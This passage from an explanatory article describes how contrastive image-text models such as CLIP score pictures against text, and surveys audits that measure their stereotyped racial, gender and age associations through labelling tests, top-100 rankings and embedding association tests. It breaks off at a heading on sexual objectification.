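# Stereotyped associations in contrastive image-text models, and how to audit for them before deployment

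## How image-text models match pictures with words

A contrastive image-text model uses two neural networks, one for images and one for text, to score how well a picture matches a piece of writing. OpenAI released the best-known one, CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), in January 2021. Google's ALIGN and SigLIP work on the same principle, as do the models that research groups have trained with OpenCLIP, an open-source version of the CLIP software. Developers train all of these models on pictures from the web and the text that accompanies them. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) describes this approach as the dominant way to obtain general-purpose visual representations.

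These models also associate some groups of people more strongly than others with crime, certain jobs or unpleasant words. OpenAI looked for such associations in its 2021 audit of CLIP, and researchers have since devised many other tests. The meaning of a test result depends on how the score is calculated and how a product uses it.

### From two encoders to one score

Each of the two networks is an encoder, which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) describes the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. Its image encoder takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, divides it into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and outputs 512 numbers. The text encoder also outputs 512 numbers, whatever the length of the sentence. Because the two lists have the same length, they can be compared directly. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which scales each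 list so that the squares of its numbers add up to one, multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The result lies between -1 and 1.

In practice the scores fall in a much narrower range. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative value, and most of their scores were between roughly 0 and 0.4. Part of the reason is that pictures and texts occupy separate regions of the shared space. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found this separation, called the "modality gap", in all six models they measured from the CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP families. So even an excellent caption scores far below 1, and a similarity of 0.27 means little on its own, but comparing scores still works. For example, on COCO, a collection of photographs with human-written captions, the ViT-B/32 model picked the right match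 from 256 candidates 71% of the time.

### Training on web images and their alt-text

The words mostly come from alt-text, the text in a web page's code that stands in for an image. Screen readers read it aloud to blind users, and search engines use it to index the page. Its quality varies. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes training ALIGN on 1.8 billion pairs after only light cleaning, and its examples range from "motorcycle front wheel" to "file london barge race 2 jpg". OpenAI was more selective with CLIP, running about 500,000 search queries and keeping up to 20,000 pairs for each, for a total of 400 million. Nobody wrote the text in either dataset for the purpose of training a model.

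Training proceeds in batches. A batch of *N* pairs gives *N*² possible combinations of picture and text, of which *N* are the original pairs. The training procedure treats all the others as mismatches. ALIGN's batches held 16,384 pairs, so each picture had one right text and 16,383 wrong ones. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write the standard contrastive loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as follows:

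$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding of picture *i* and *y<sub>i</sub>* that of its text, both scaled to length one, so that *x<sub>i</sub>* · *y<sub>i</sub>* is their cosine similarity. The factor *t* scales the similarities and is learned during training. The left-hand fraction, from image to text, is the share that a picture's own text takes among all the texts in the batch. The right-hand fraction, from text to image, is the share that a text's own picture takes among all the pictures. A model that could not tell the pairs apart would give 1/*N* for both. The loss approaches zero as both shares approach 1 for every pair. SigLIP drops the two sums and treats each of the *N*² combinations as a separate yes-or-no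 decision on whether the picture and text belong together.

This formula does not distinguish words that describe a picture from words that merely tend to appear beside pictures of that kind. If web pages put "glamorous" next to photographs of women more often than photographs of men, training can lower the loss by moving photographs of women towards "glamorous", including those where the word has no basis. The pairs treated as mismatches are also unreliable, as Zhai and colleagues acknowledge. In a batch with twenty pictures of doctors, the caption "portrait of a doctor" counts as wrong for nineteen of them.

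### What products do with the score

Zero-shot use means comparing pictures with text prompts without training the model further. To label a picture, the user puts each candidate label into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and computes the cosine similarity between the picture and every phrase. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, uses the softmax function, the same kind of fraction that appears in the loss, to convert these similarities into probabilities. ALIGN reaches 76.4% accuracy on the ImageNet object-recognition benchmark in this way, without using any of the benchmark's training pictures.

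The scaling factor has a large effect at this point. The code in OpenAI's *CLIP* repository multiplies every similarity by 100 before the softmax. Suppose a picture of a woman in a white coat scores 0.27 with "a photo of a nurse" and 0.25 with "a photo of a doctor". The scaled scores are 27 and 25, and the probability of "nurse" is

$$\frac{e^{27}}{e^{27}+e^{25}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}}\approx 0.88$$

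That leaves 12% for "doctor". A gap of 0.02, about a twentieth of the range in which scores usually fall, is enough to produce a confident label. For a given list of labels, the probabilities depend only on the gaps between similarities, so 0.12 and 0.10 would also give 88% and 12%, although neither label would then fit the picture well. Changing the list also changes the probabilities. Adding "a photo of a pharmacist" with a similarity of 0.26 would give 67% for nurse, 24% for pharmacist and 9% for doctor.

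Percentages from different model families are hard to compare. According to *BiCLIP* (2026), users usually put SigLIP's scores through a softmax too, even though SigLIP is trained to score each image-text pair independently. *Language as a Label* (2025) found that, as a result, SigLIP's probabilities are spread more evenly across labels than those of CLIP-style models. An 80% confidence cut-off, for example, would therefore behave differently if a company swapped one model for the other.

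An image search system doesn't need probabilities. It encodes the query, ranks every picture by cosine similarity to it and shows the top results. The query can also be a picture, in which case the text encoder isn't used, as in the product search tests in *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026). Because users see only the top of the ranking, a modest difference between groups' average scores can have a large effect on what they see. For example, suppose a collection has as many pictures of men as of women, and each group's scores for "engineer" follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the men's average is 0.02 higher, men fill about 87% of the top tenth of the results.

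Dataset builders use the score as a filter, removing pairs that fall below a fixed threshold, so its actual value matters. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes an open collection of image-text pairs taken from the web and filtered this way. The builders removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 with an OpenAI CLIP model, and other pairs that scored below 0.26 with a multilingual version of CLIP. This removed about 90% of the original 50 billion pairs and left just under 6 billion. For the earlier *LAION-400M* (2021), the builders chose a threshold of 0.3 after looking at examples. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes the next step, in which developers train a new CLIP model on the remaining pairs. One model's associations can thus affect which pictures of people a later model learns from.

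Developers also use the same kind of embeddings to rate the quality of pictures and captions. Hessel and colleagues score a machine-written caption by its cosine similarity with the picture, multiplied by 2.5 to spread the values out. LAION's builders fitted a linear model to CLIP embeddings and used it to select 120 million "aesthetic" images. Some recommendation systems also use such embeddings, including Pinterest's, which uses the company's PinCLIP model.

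Captioning systems, and chatbots that accept pictures, reuse only the image encoder. A small network called the projector passes the encoder's output to a language model, which writes the text. *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the projector in LLaVA-NeXT, an open model of this type, as a two-layer network that maps CLIP's features into the space where the language model represents words. DeepSeek-VL2 uses features from SigLIP and a second encoder. These systems do not compare the picture with a list of prompts. The language model typically receives hundreds of vectors, one for each patch of the picture, whereas search and labelling use a single embedding.

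Developers of multimodal language models differ in whether they train the image encoder. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined 70 image encoders with three language models and trained only the projector and the language model. BLIP-2 also keeps the encoder frozen, according to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026). The second stage of LLaVA-NeXT's training changes the encoder too, so a bias test on the original CLIP tests a somewhat different network from the one in LLaVA-NeXT.

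### Two kinds of bias

A stereotyped association is a model's systematic tendency to match one social group more strongly than another with a concept that defines neither group. Scoring pictures of women higher than pictures of men with the word "nurse" is an example, but doing so with "woman" is not, because that word defines the group. The concept need not be an insult. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) includes flattering and neutral generalisations in its definition of stereotyping for language systems, and the same seems right for pictures. A performance disparity is a difference in accuracy between groups.

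A model can have stereotyped associations without unequal accuracy between groups, or the reverse, though people often confuse the two. For example, two models might label photographs of 100 women and 100 men, with 50 doctors and 50 nurses in each group, as "doctor" or "nurse". Model A mislabels ten of the female doctors as nurses and ten of the male nurses as doctors, and makes no other mistakes. Model B mislabels 15 doctors and 15 nurses among the women, and five of each among the men.

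| | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | Women labelled "nurse" | Men labelled "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 60 | 40 |
| Model B | 70% | 90% | 50 | 50 |

Model A has a stereotyped association but no gap in overall accuracy. Model B is much worse at recognising women's jobs, but its errors don't favour either job. Measuring accuracy by both job and gender would reveal Model A's association, since it gets 80% of the women doctors right and all of the men. But accuracy can't be compared for labels such as "criminal" or "trustworthy", because nothing in a portrait makes them correct. An auditor can still measure whether the model gives such a label to one group more often.

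### Two kinds of harm

*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of harm that a system can cause. An allocational harm is the unfair loss of an opportunity or resource, such as a job, a loan or a flat. A representational harm occurs when a system lowers a group's standing by demeaning its members, stereotyping them or failing to recognise them. Katzman and colleagues add that correct labels can also cause representational harm. If a tagger labels men's pictures with their professions and women's pictures with their looks, every label may be correct, but the pattern still suggests that work is what matters about men.

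Katzman and colleagues regard vision systems as less prone to allocational harm, because companies seldom use them to hand out opportunities. But the risk depends on the product. An image search that shows mostly men for "engineer" gives a skewed portrayal of engineers. If a freelance marketplace ranks profile photographs by their match with "engineer", women can lose work because of the same scores. Corvi and colleagues also list quality-of-service harms, in which a product works less well for some groups. Performance disparities fit most naturally in this category. Still, a measurement alone doesn't establish which harm is involved. Katzman and colleagues show that each of five common ways of measuring bias in image taggers could be used to study several types of representational harm, and they recommend that researchers name the harm they have in mind.

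### Perceived attributes, and where to measure

All of these comparisons require sorting pictures into groups. Auditors rarely know how the people shown would describe themselves, so annotators or a classifier label gender, race, age or skin tone from the picture. These labels record perceived attributes, which is appropriate for some questions because the model, like most people who look at search results, has only the picture. But they can't support claims about people's actual identities. Katzman and colleagues object that such sorting denies people the chance to identify themselves, and that a binary gender label assumes gender is visible and has only two values. Both problems apply to any audit that uses these labels, but without group labels an audit could not detect differences between groups.

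Auditors must also choose where to measure bias. Intrinsic bias is bias in the model's embeddings, such as a higher average similarity of "engineer" to pictures of men than to pictures of women. Downstream bias is bias in the output of a system built on the model, such as its search results or captions. Bias transfer is the extent to which intrinsic bias predicts downstream bias.

An association measured in the embeddings does not automatically carry over to a product's output, even when the product uses cosine similarity directly. A difference of 0.02 in similarity can shift the probabilities of two labels from 50% each to 88% and 12%, and it can fill the top of a search page with images of one group. In a filter with a threshold of 0.28, the same difference changes the outcome only for pairs that already score close to 0.28. Captioning systems add a projector, a language model and further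 training between the embedding and the output, and any of these could weaken an association or add a new one.

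## Tests that ask the model to label pictures of people

The most direct way to look for stereotyped associations is to have a model label pictures of people. The auditor collects roughly equal numbers of face pictures from each group, gives the model a fixed list of labels, and records the label it scores as most similar to each picture. The result is a set of rates, such as the percentage of women and of men that the model labels "thief".

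Most of these audits use FairFace, a collection of 108,501 pictures of faces, mainly from Flickr. Annotators sorted the pictures into two genders, seven racial groups and nine age bands, so all the group labels reflect how the annotators perceived the people pictured.

### OpenAI's audit of CLIP

OpenAI reported the earliest of these tests in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) presents the same experiments and discusses in more detail what they mean for people who write their own labels. The team gave CLIP 10,000 FairFace pictures and 21 labels. Fourteen named a race and a gender, four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"), and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

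| Perceived race | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9% of all the pictures, but to 14.4% of the pictures of Black people, nearly twice the rate for the next highest group. It gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of the pictures of men and 9.8% of the pictures of women.

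White people received the crime labels most often, well ahead of Black people, which is not the stereotype most readers would expect. Neither paper explains this, but the other labels on the list may. Some of them named a race, and CLIP was poor at recognising "white" as a description. In a separate test of race classification, it was right for 58.3% of the pictures in the White category and 91.3% of the others. People who write web captions seldom mention that someone is white, so "white man" is probably a weak match for a picture of a white man, and "suspicious person" can more easily score higher. "East Asian man" may be a strong match that almost always scores highest. If so, the crime column partly measures how well the race labels match the pictures.

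The results by age are the clearest evidence that the list of labels affects the outcome. Pictures of people under 20 were the most likely to receive each kind of offensive label, crime-related and non-human, so the team added the label "child" and reran the test. The table gives the share of pictures that received either kind.

| Perceived age | Original list | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
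| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

The original labels for people all named men or women, so none fit young children. Adding the label "child" cut the rate at which young children received offensive labels by almost nine tenths and barely changed the rates for adults. Children aged three to nine had received offensive labels more than twice as often as people in their twenties, but after the change they received them less than a third as often. Agarwal and colleagues call the choice of labels "class design" and regard it as a source of bias in its own right, because developers can give CLIP any labels they choose and get a result.

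### Members of Congress and the probability threshold

OpenAI also tested CLIP on pictures of Members of the US Congress. CLIP sorted them into men and women with 100% accuracy, so errors in recognising gender can't explain its results in the occupation test that followed. In that test, the team offered 300 occupations as labels and kept every label whose probability exceeded a threshold, not only the best match.

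With the threshold at 4%, the leading labels for both men and women included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". When Agarwal and colleagues lowered it to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. An even split over 300 labels would give each one 0.33%, so the lower threshold lets in labels that the model scores only slightly higher than that. They also found that the labels were worse in general at this threshold. A product that stores every label above a low cut-off, for instance to make a photo archive searchable, might well reveal these associations, while one that shows only the best label would not.

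The team repeated the test with a second list of all the labels that image-tagging services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned for the same pictures. CLIP attached words about hair and appearance more often to women, and high-status occupations such as "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. It attached only four occupations more often to women: "newscaster", "television presenter", "newsreader" and "judge". At a lower threshold of 0.5%, "executive" appeared for women as well, and the labels most typical of men became items of clothing such as "suit" and "tie". The words that described women's appearance remained uncommon for men. An auditor's account of how CLIP describes male politicians would therefore depend on the threshold used.

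### Skin tone and a standard list of objects

OpenAI's team chose its offensive labels deliberately, whereas *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the 1,000 everyday categories of ImageNet and adds only "people" and "face". Twenty of the ImageNet categories count as harmful when a model applies them to a person: 18 kinds of ape and monkey, plus "pig" and "cockroach".

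The study, by researchers at Meta, also used better pictures. Its main dataset, Casual Conversations v2, consists of videos of 5,567 participants from seven countries, who stated their own age and gender.

 

The dataset also records apparent skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types from lightest to darkest. The researchers cropped the faces, took the five best-matching labels for each, and counted a result as harmful if at least three were on the harmful list.

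On average, this happened for 72.9% of the faces of the darkest-skinned participants and 21.6% of the faces of lighter-skinned ones. BLIP-2, a newer model that scored better than CLIP on standard benchmarks, had lower rates of 44.5% and 6.7%, but the ratio between them was larger. The ViT-B/32 version of CLIP produced harmful results more often for cisgender women (57.5%) than for cisgender men (27.5%), while BLIP-2 did so more often for the men (45.7%) than for the women (33.6%).

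The scoring rule inflates these rates. Only two labels on the list, "people" and "face", plainly describe a person, so at least three of the top five always had to be something else. A few others, such as "sunglasses" and "sweatshirt", might suit a particular picture, but monkey labels may outrank most of the ImageNet objects because monkeys have faces. The rates therefore don't show that CLIP usually mistakes dark-skinned people for animals. The comparison between skin tones is more informative, because the same list and rule applied to everyone. Poor lighting or an awkward pose in a single video can't fully explain the results, since 245 participants received harmful results in all of their videos.

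Hazirbas and colleagues also weighted each harmful result by the model's confidence in it. BLIP-2 had lower weighted rates than every version of CLIP, and larger versions of CLIP were more confident in their harmful labels than smaller versions were.

### Ranking faces by word

Two other audits reverse the procedure by taking one word at a time and finding the faces that match it best, so the results for one word don't depend on the other words.

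In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compiled So-B-IT, a list of 374 words covering ten types of bias, including crime, health, occupation, religion and appearance. They put each word into a phrase such as "a photo of an ambitious person", ranked FairFace pictures by cosine similarity to the phrase, and looked at who appeared in the top 100. Because FairFace has about the same number of pictures for each combination of race and gender, an unbiased ranking should return roughly equal numbers from each group.

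The authors summarise the mix with normalised entropy. If *p<sub>g</sub>* is the share of group *g* in the top 100 and there are *m* groups, it is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{g=1}^{m} p_g \log p_g$$

The value is 1 when all groups have equal shares and 0 when one group fills all 100 places. For two genders, a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.47. The measure shows how uneven a result is, but not which group has the largest share or whether the word is an insult.

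The audit covered four versions of CLIP: OpenAI's original, an OpenCLIP model, a version trained on face pictures, and DebiasCLIP, which its developers had adjusted to reduce gender bias. Gender differences were largest for occupations, and racial differences were largest for religion, politics and education. In OpenCLIP, Indian women made up more than half of the top 100 faces for "homemaker", compared with about seven in an even ranking.

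Hamidieh and colleagues also list the word most strongly associated with each racial group within each type of bias. In the crime category, these include "psychopath" for White people, "felon" for Black people and "terrorist" for Middle Eastern people. This list can mislead, because the top word in a category full of unpleasant words will nearly always be unpleasant. The scores are more useful. They measure, in standard deviations, how far a group's average similarity to the word is from everyone else's. "Terrorist" scored 1.05 for Middle Eastern people, about three times the scores of "psychopath" for White people (0.32) and "felon" for Black people (0.37).

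DebiasCLIP had the least gender bias and the most racial bias of the four models. The paper concludes that removing one bias can strengthen another. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of debiasing, because DebiasCLIP is based on the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP and the OpenAI model it was compared with was ViT-B/32.

Those two versions can differ greatly even without any debiasing. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used the same top-100 method to audit 33 healthcare roles in two versions of OpenAI's CLIP and two of OpenCLIP. For "dermatologist", men made up 78% of the faces with OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and 24% with its ViT-B/32. The two OpenCLIP models gave 81% and 13%. The average of the four is 49%, close to an even split, although none of the models was balanced.

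Other roles were far more stable:

| Role | Men in the top 100, average of four models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance driver | 91% | 88–95% |
| Hospital guard | 83% | 77–92% |
| Paramedic | 76% | 73–79% |
| Hospital receptionist | 10% | 0–28% |
| Nurse | 4% | 1–10% |

The associations in the paper's title are real but weaker. On average, 68% of the faces for "surgeon" were men and 33% were Indian, while 80% of those for "speech therapist" were women and 30% were White. An even ranking would give each racial group about 14%. Results also varied more between models for race than for gender. For "occupational therapist", each of the four models ranked a different racial group first.

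Siddiqui and colleagues call age the most dominant bias because adults aged 20 to 49 filled most places for nearly every role. They compared the results with an even split between people under 20, people aged 20 to 49, and people 50 and over. That seems a poor standard here, since hardly anyone under 20 is a cardiologist. The shortage of older faces more plausibly reflects a stereotype.

### The same labels in ten languages

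Auditors can also change the list of labels by translating it. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) audited four multilingual models: M-CLIP, NLLB-CLIP, CAPIVARA-CLIP and Google's SigLIP 2. They used FairFace and a second set of face pictures, and tested ten languages, including English, Spanish, Finnish and Xhosa. The labels included OpenAI's race, crime and non-human terms, along with words for warmth, such as "trustworthy", and for power, such as "confident". Within one model, a picture has the same embedding whatever the language of the prompt, so any difference between languages must come from the translation or the text encoder.

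In one study, every multilingual model had a stronger gender skew than its English-only baseline, and languages with strong grammatical gender, such as Spanish and French, magnified every type of bias measured. Models that use one shared text encoder for all languages also carried English gender stereotypes into languages without grammatical gender. SigLIP 2 reduced the skews for warmth and power but kept the crime associations, and in Xhosa it amplified them.

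Al Sahili and colleagues measure skew as the relative gap between two groups' scores, so a value of 1 means that one score is double the other. The text of the May 2025 version of their paper gives NLLB-CLIP a gender skew of 2.58 for crime labels in English, against 0.23 for the larger OpenAI CLIP. However, the detailed results list 2.58 as the race skew and 0.07 as the gender skew. If the detailed results are correct, NLLB-CLIP had less gender skew than the OpenAI baseline on these labels, which conflicts with the paper's main claim.

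On FairFace pictures, M-CLIP gave non-human labels to 0.39% of people with English prompts and 3.76% with Xhosa prompts. For NLLB-CLIP, the rate rose from 0.18% to 2.27%. The paper links the higher rates to a mismatch between the prompts and the models' vocabulary. If a text encoder has seen little Xhosa, its embedding for "a photo of a black woman" may be nearly arbitrary, and the label the model chooses may be too. The higher rates would then reflect poor language ability rather than a stereotype, but a Xhosa-speaking user would still see the same offensive labels.

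Translation can also introduce gender. Spanish has separate words for a male thief (*ladrón*) and a female one (*ladrona*), and defaulting to the masculine can lead the model to score pictures of men higher. The prompts were translated with an OpenAI language model, and the paper acknowledges that that model's errors and biases affect the measurements.

### Does the forced choice create the result?

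One objection to labelling tests is that they produce the associations they report. The model has to pick from a fixed list, so if few of the labels suit the picture, it can pick an offensive one simply because the others fit poorly. The "child" experiment and the effect of the top-five rule in Meta's study both support this objection.

In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) kept OpenAI's seven offensive labels but replaced the 14 labels for race and gender with one, "human being". They used pictures from the Chicago Face Database of 597 people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts, who had stated their own race and gender. OpenAI's CLIP chose "human being" for only 13.4% of them and an offensive label for the rest. With OpenAI's original list, the same ViT-L/14 version had given offensive labels to roughly a fifth of the FairFace pictures.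 The two sets of pictures differ, but the change in labels probably accounts for most of the increase, since hardly anyone captions a portrait "human being".

The objection therefore holds for the absolute rates. A figure such as 87% describes one model with one list of labels, and is very weak evidence of how often the model would produce an insult elsewhere.

Models can give very different results even with the same list of labels. Birhane and colleagues gave the same eight labels and 597 pictures to two OpenCLIP models with the same architecture, one trained on LAION-400M and the other on the English part of LAION-5B. The first labelled 14.0% of the Black men "criminal", and the second labelled 77.4%. For Black women, the figures were 21.2% and 41.3%. Because the list was the same, these gaps must come from what the models learned. *DataComp* (2023), a project on how to build better image-text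 datasets, repeated OpenAI's test on its own models and also found that they misclassified a significant proportion of people as criminals.

Competition between labels also cannot explain the results of the ranking audits, because they test each word separately. Ranking also forces a result, since there is always a top 100, however badly the faces fit the word. But if a model did not associate "nurse" with gender, its top 100 would contain similar numbers of men and women. In the healthcare audit, all four models returned at least 90% women.

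The differences between groups are harder to dismiss than the absolute rates, but they also depend on the list of labels. Adding "child" to the list reversed the comparison between children and young adults, and the high rate of crime-related labels for White people in OpenAI's test may be due to weak competing labels. A gap found with a single list is therefore weak evidence about what the model would do with another. It is much better evidence of a learned association if it persists across several reasonable lists or across word-by-word rankings.

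None of these tests measures how often a real product would apply such labels. A photo app that can only choose between "beach", "birthday" and "dog" cannot label anyone a thief, whatever its model has learned, while a search box accepts any word a user types. A label intended for other kinds of pictures can also be offensive when a product applies it to a person. In 2015, as Birhane and colleagues recall, Google's photo app labelled pictures of Jacky Alciné and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". "Gorilla" is an ordinary label for pictures of animals and one of the 1,000 ImageNet categories that developers routinely reuse.

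## Tests that measure association between embeddings

An association test replaces the list of competing labels with two sets of words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. The auditor calculates how much closer a picture's embedding is to one set than to the other, without having to assign the picture a label. The result is an effect size, a difference expressed in standard deviations.

### From reaction times to embeddings

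The method comes from the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced in 1998. In the test, people sort words or pictures by pressing one of two keys. Most people respond faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of an association.

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan applied the same idea to word embeddings learned from web text. They used cosine similarity in place of reaction time and reproduced a range of biases known from studies of people. They also found that the closer a job's name was to words for women, the larger the share of women among American workers in that job, with a correlation of 0.88.

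Steed and Caliskan extended the test to models trained only on pictures in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (2020). They replicated eight human biases, from a preference for flowers over insects to biases about race and gender. CLIP then let researchers compare pictures with words directly, and Caliskan co-wrote several of the main studies of this kind.

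### Calculating the score

The single-category embedding association test, or SC-EAT, scores one item at a time. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, adapted it to pictures in CLIP. If *i* is the embedding of a picture, and *A* and *B* are the embeddings of two sets of words, the effect size is

$$d(i,A,B)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(i,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(i,b)}{\operatorname{std}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(i,x)}$$

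Suppose a picture has similarities of 0.26, 0.25, 0.27 and 0.26 to four unpleasant words, and 0.24, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.24 to four pleasant ones. The averages are 0.26 and 0.24, a difference of 0.02. The sample standard deviation of all eight numbers is about 0.013, so the effect size is 0.02 / 0.013, or about 1.5.

A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the difference. The auditor pools the eight similarities, splits them into two sets of four in every possible way, and counts how often the first set's average exceeds the second's by at least 0.02. Two of the 70 splits meet this threshold, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.03. Longer lists have too many splits to try, so the auditor draws a random sample. A low *p*-value means that randomly dividing these particular words would seldom produce a gap this large, but it does not show that other words would give the same result.

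To compare pictures of two groups, *X* and *Y*, the auditor first calculates the top half of the fraction above for every picture. Calling that quantity *s*, the effect size is

$$d(X,Y,A,B)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

The permutation test then reshuffles the pictures between the two groups.

### Why a large effect size can rest on a small difference

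Researchers usually follow the statistician Jacob Cohen in calling an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. By that standard, the effect in the example is very large. But because the effect size is divided by the standard deviation, it doesn't indicate how large the average difference was. If every similarity in the example were ten times closer to 0.25, the average difference would be only 0.002, but the effect size would still be about 1.5.

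A product that compares labels would behave very differently in the two cases. A gap of 0.02 produces a confident label, as in the earlier nurse example, while a gap of 0.002 gives probabilities of 55% and 45%. The effect size measures only how cleanly the two sets of similarities separate, so an auditor also needs the raw difference to judge how the separation might affect the product's labels.

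In *Multimodal Bias*, Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023) audited CLIP for gender bias using 1,260 pictures from Google searches for "man" and "woman" in nine world regions. They had CLIP label the pictures from lists of 100 occupations and 308 adjectives, then measured how close the labels were to words such as "he" and "she". For occupations, the effect size was 1.472, but the difference before standardising was only 0.006. (The paper's text gives the effect size as 1.96, which conflicts with its table.) The practical effect of a 0.006 gap is hard to judge because this test compares words with words, while labelling and search compare pictures with words.

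"Beautician" and "housekeeper" made up 43% of the occupations CLIP assigned to women, while "chief executive officer" was the most common for men. Occupations whose embeddings were closer to words for men tended to have higher median salaries in the United States, with a correlation of 0.68.

Effect sizes from different papers may not be comparable either. When the two sets are the same size, the formulas above can only give values between -2 and 2. Some researchers instead divide by the spread within each group, which removes this limit. The example's effect size would then be about 2.4.

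### American identity

In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) adapted psychological studies that found that Americans implicitly equate being American with being White. They used photographs from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects were all recruited in the United States. One test compared eight "we" words, including "our" and "familiar", with eight "they" words, including "themselves" and "other". Three SC-EATs used a phrase as the single item and the photographs as the two sets, reversing the usual roles.

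The table gives the results for CLIP. Positive values mean that the text lay closer to White people.

| Text | White vs Asian | White vs Black | White vs Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We" words rather than "they" words | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
| Someone who is patriotic | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Someone who is an immigrant to America | −1.19 | −0.22 | −1.41 |
| Someone who treats all races equally | −1.31 | −1.96 | −0.37 |

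If the scores follow bell curves, an effect of 0.46 means that a randomly chosen White face would score higher than a randomly chosen Asian face on the "we" words about 63% of the time. For the immigrant phrase, the Asian face would score higher about 80% of the time. The second association is much stronger. It is also easier to interpret, because it is unclear what "ourselves" stands for in a model that learned from captions.

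Wolfe and Caliskan ran the same tests on SLIP, which adds a second training task to CLIP's method, and BLIP, which can also write captions. All three models placed Asian and Latino people closer to the immigrant phrase than White people. Other results differed in direction between models. SLIP associated the "we" words with Latino people more than with White people (−0.49), and it associated equal treatment with White people more than with Black people (1.05). BLIP's score for the equal treatment comparison was −3.10, which was possible only because the study used the spread within groups.

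### Multiracial faces

*Evidence for Hypodescent* tested CLIP for the "one-drop rule", the habit of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the minority group. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan used an image generator to blend photographs of Black, Asian and Latino people into photographs of White people in steps of 5%, with 1,000 series for each pairing. They then compared each blended face with two labels, such as "a photo of a Black person" and "a photo of a White person".

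At the halfway point, CLIP assigned the minority label to 89.1% of the Asian-White women, 75.8% of the Latina-White women and 69.7% of the Black-White women. For men in the same three groups, the results were close to even, at 47.2%, 45.2% and 53.8%. In people, by contrast, psychologists had found a stronger effect for men.

A weak "White" label probably explains much of the result. In the Black-White male series, average similarity to "White" hardly changed as the faces became more White, while similarity to "Black" fell steadily. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, found a related pattern when they offered "person" alongside racial labels. CLIP matched 47.9% of White people to "person", compared with 5.0% or less of people in the other groups they list. This fits the idea that caption writers seldom mention whiteness. The two-label test also omitted "mixed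 race", which scored higher than either "Black" or "White" in the middle of the Black-White male series.

Wolfe and colleagues ran the association test last, scoring every blended face against 25 pleasant words, such as "love" and "rainbow", and 25 unpleasant ones, such as "poison" and "jail". Faces closer to the "Black" label were also closer to the unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.48 for men and 0.41 for women. The paper's *p*-values, which are below 10<sup>−90</sup>, exaggerate the certainty because each correlation covers 21,000 pictures derived from a few hundred photographs, and those pictures are far from independent.

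### Sexual objectification

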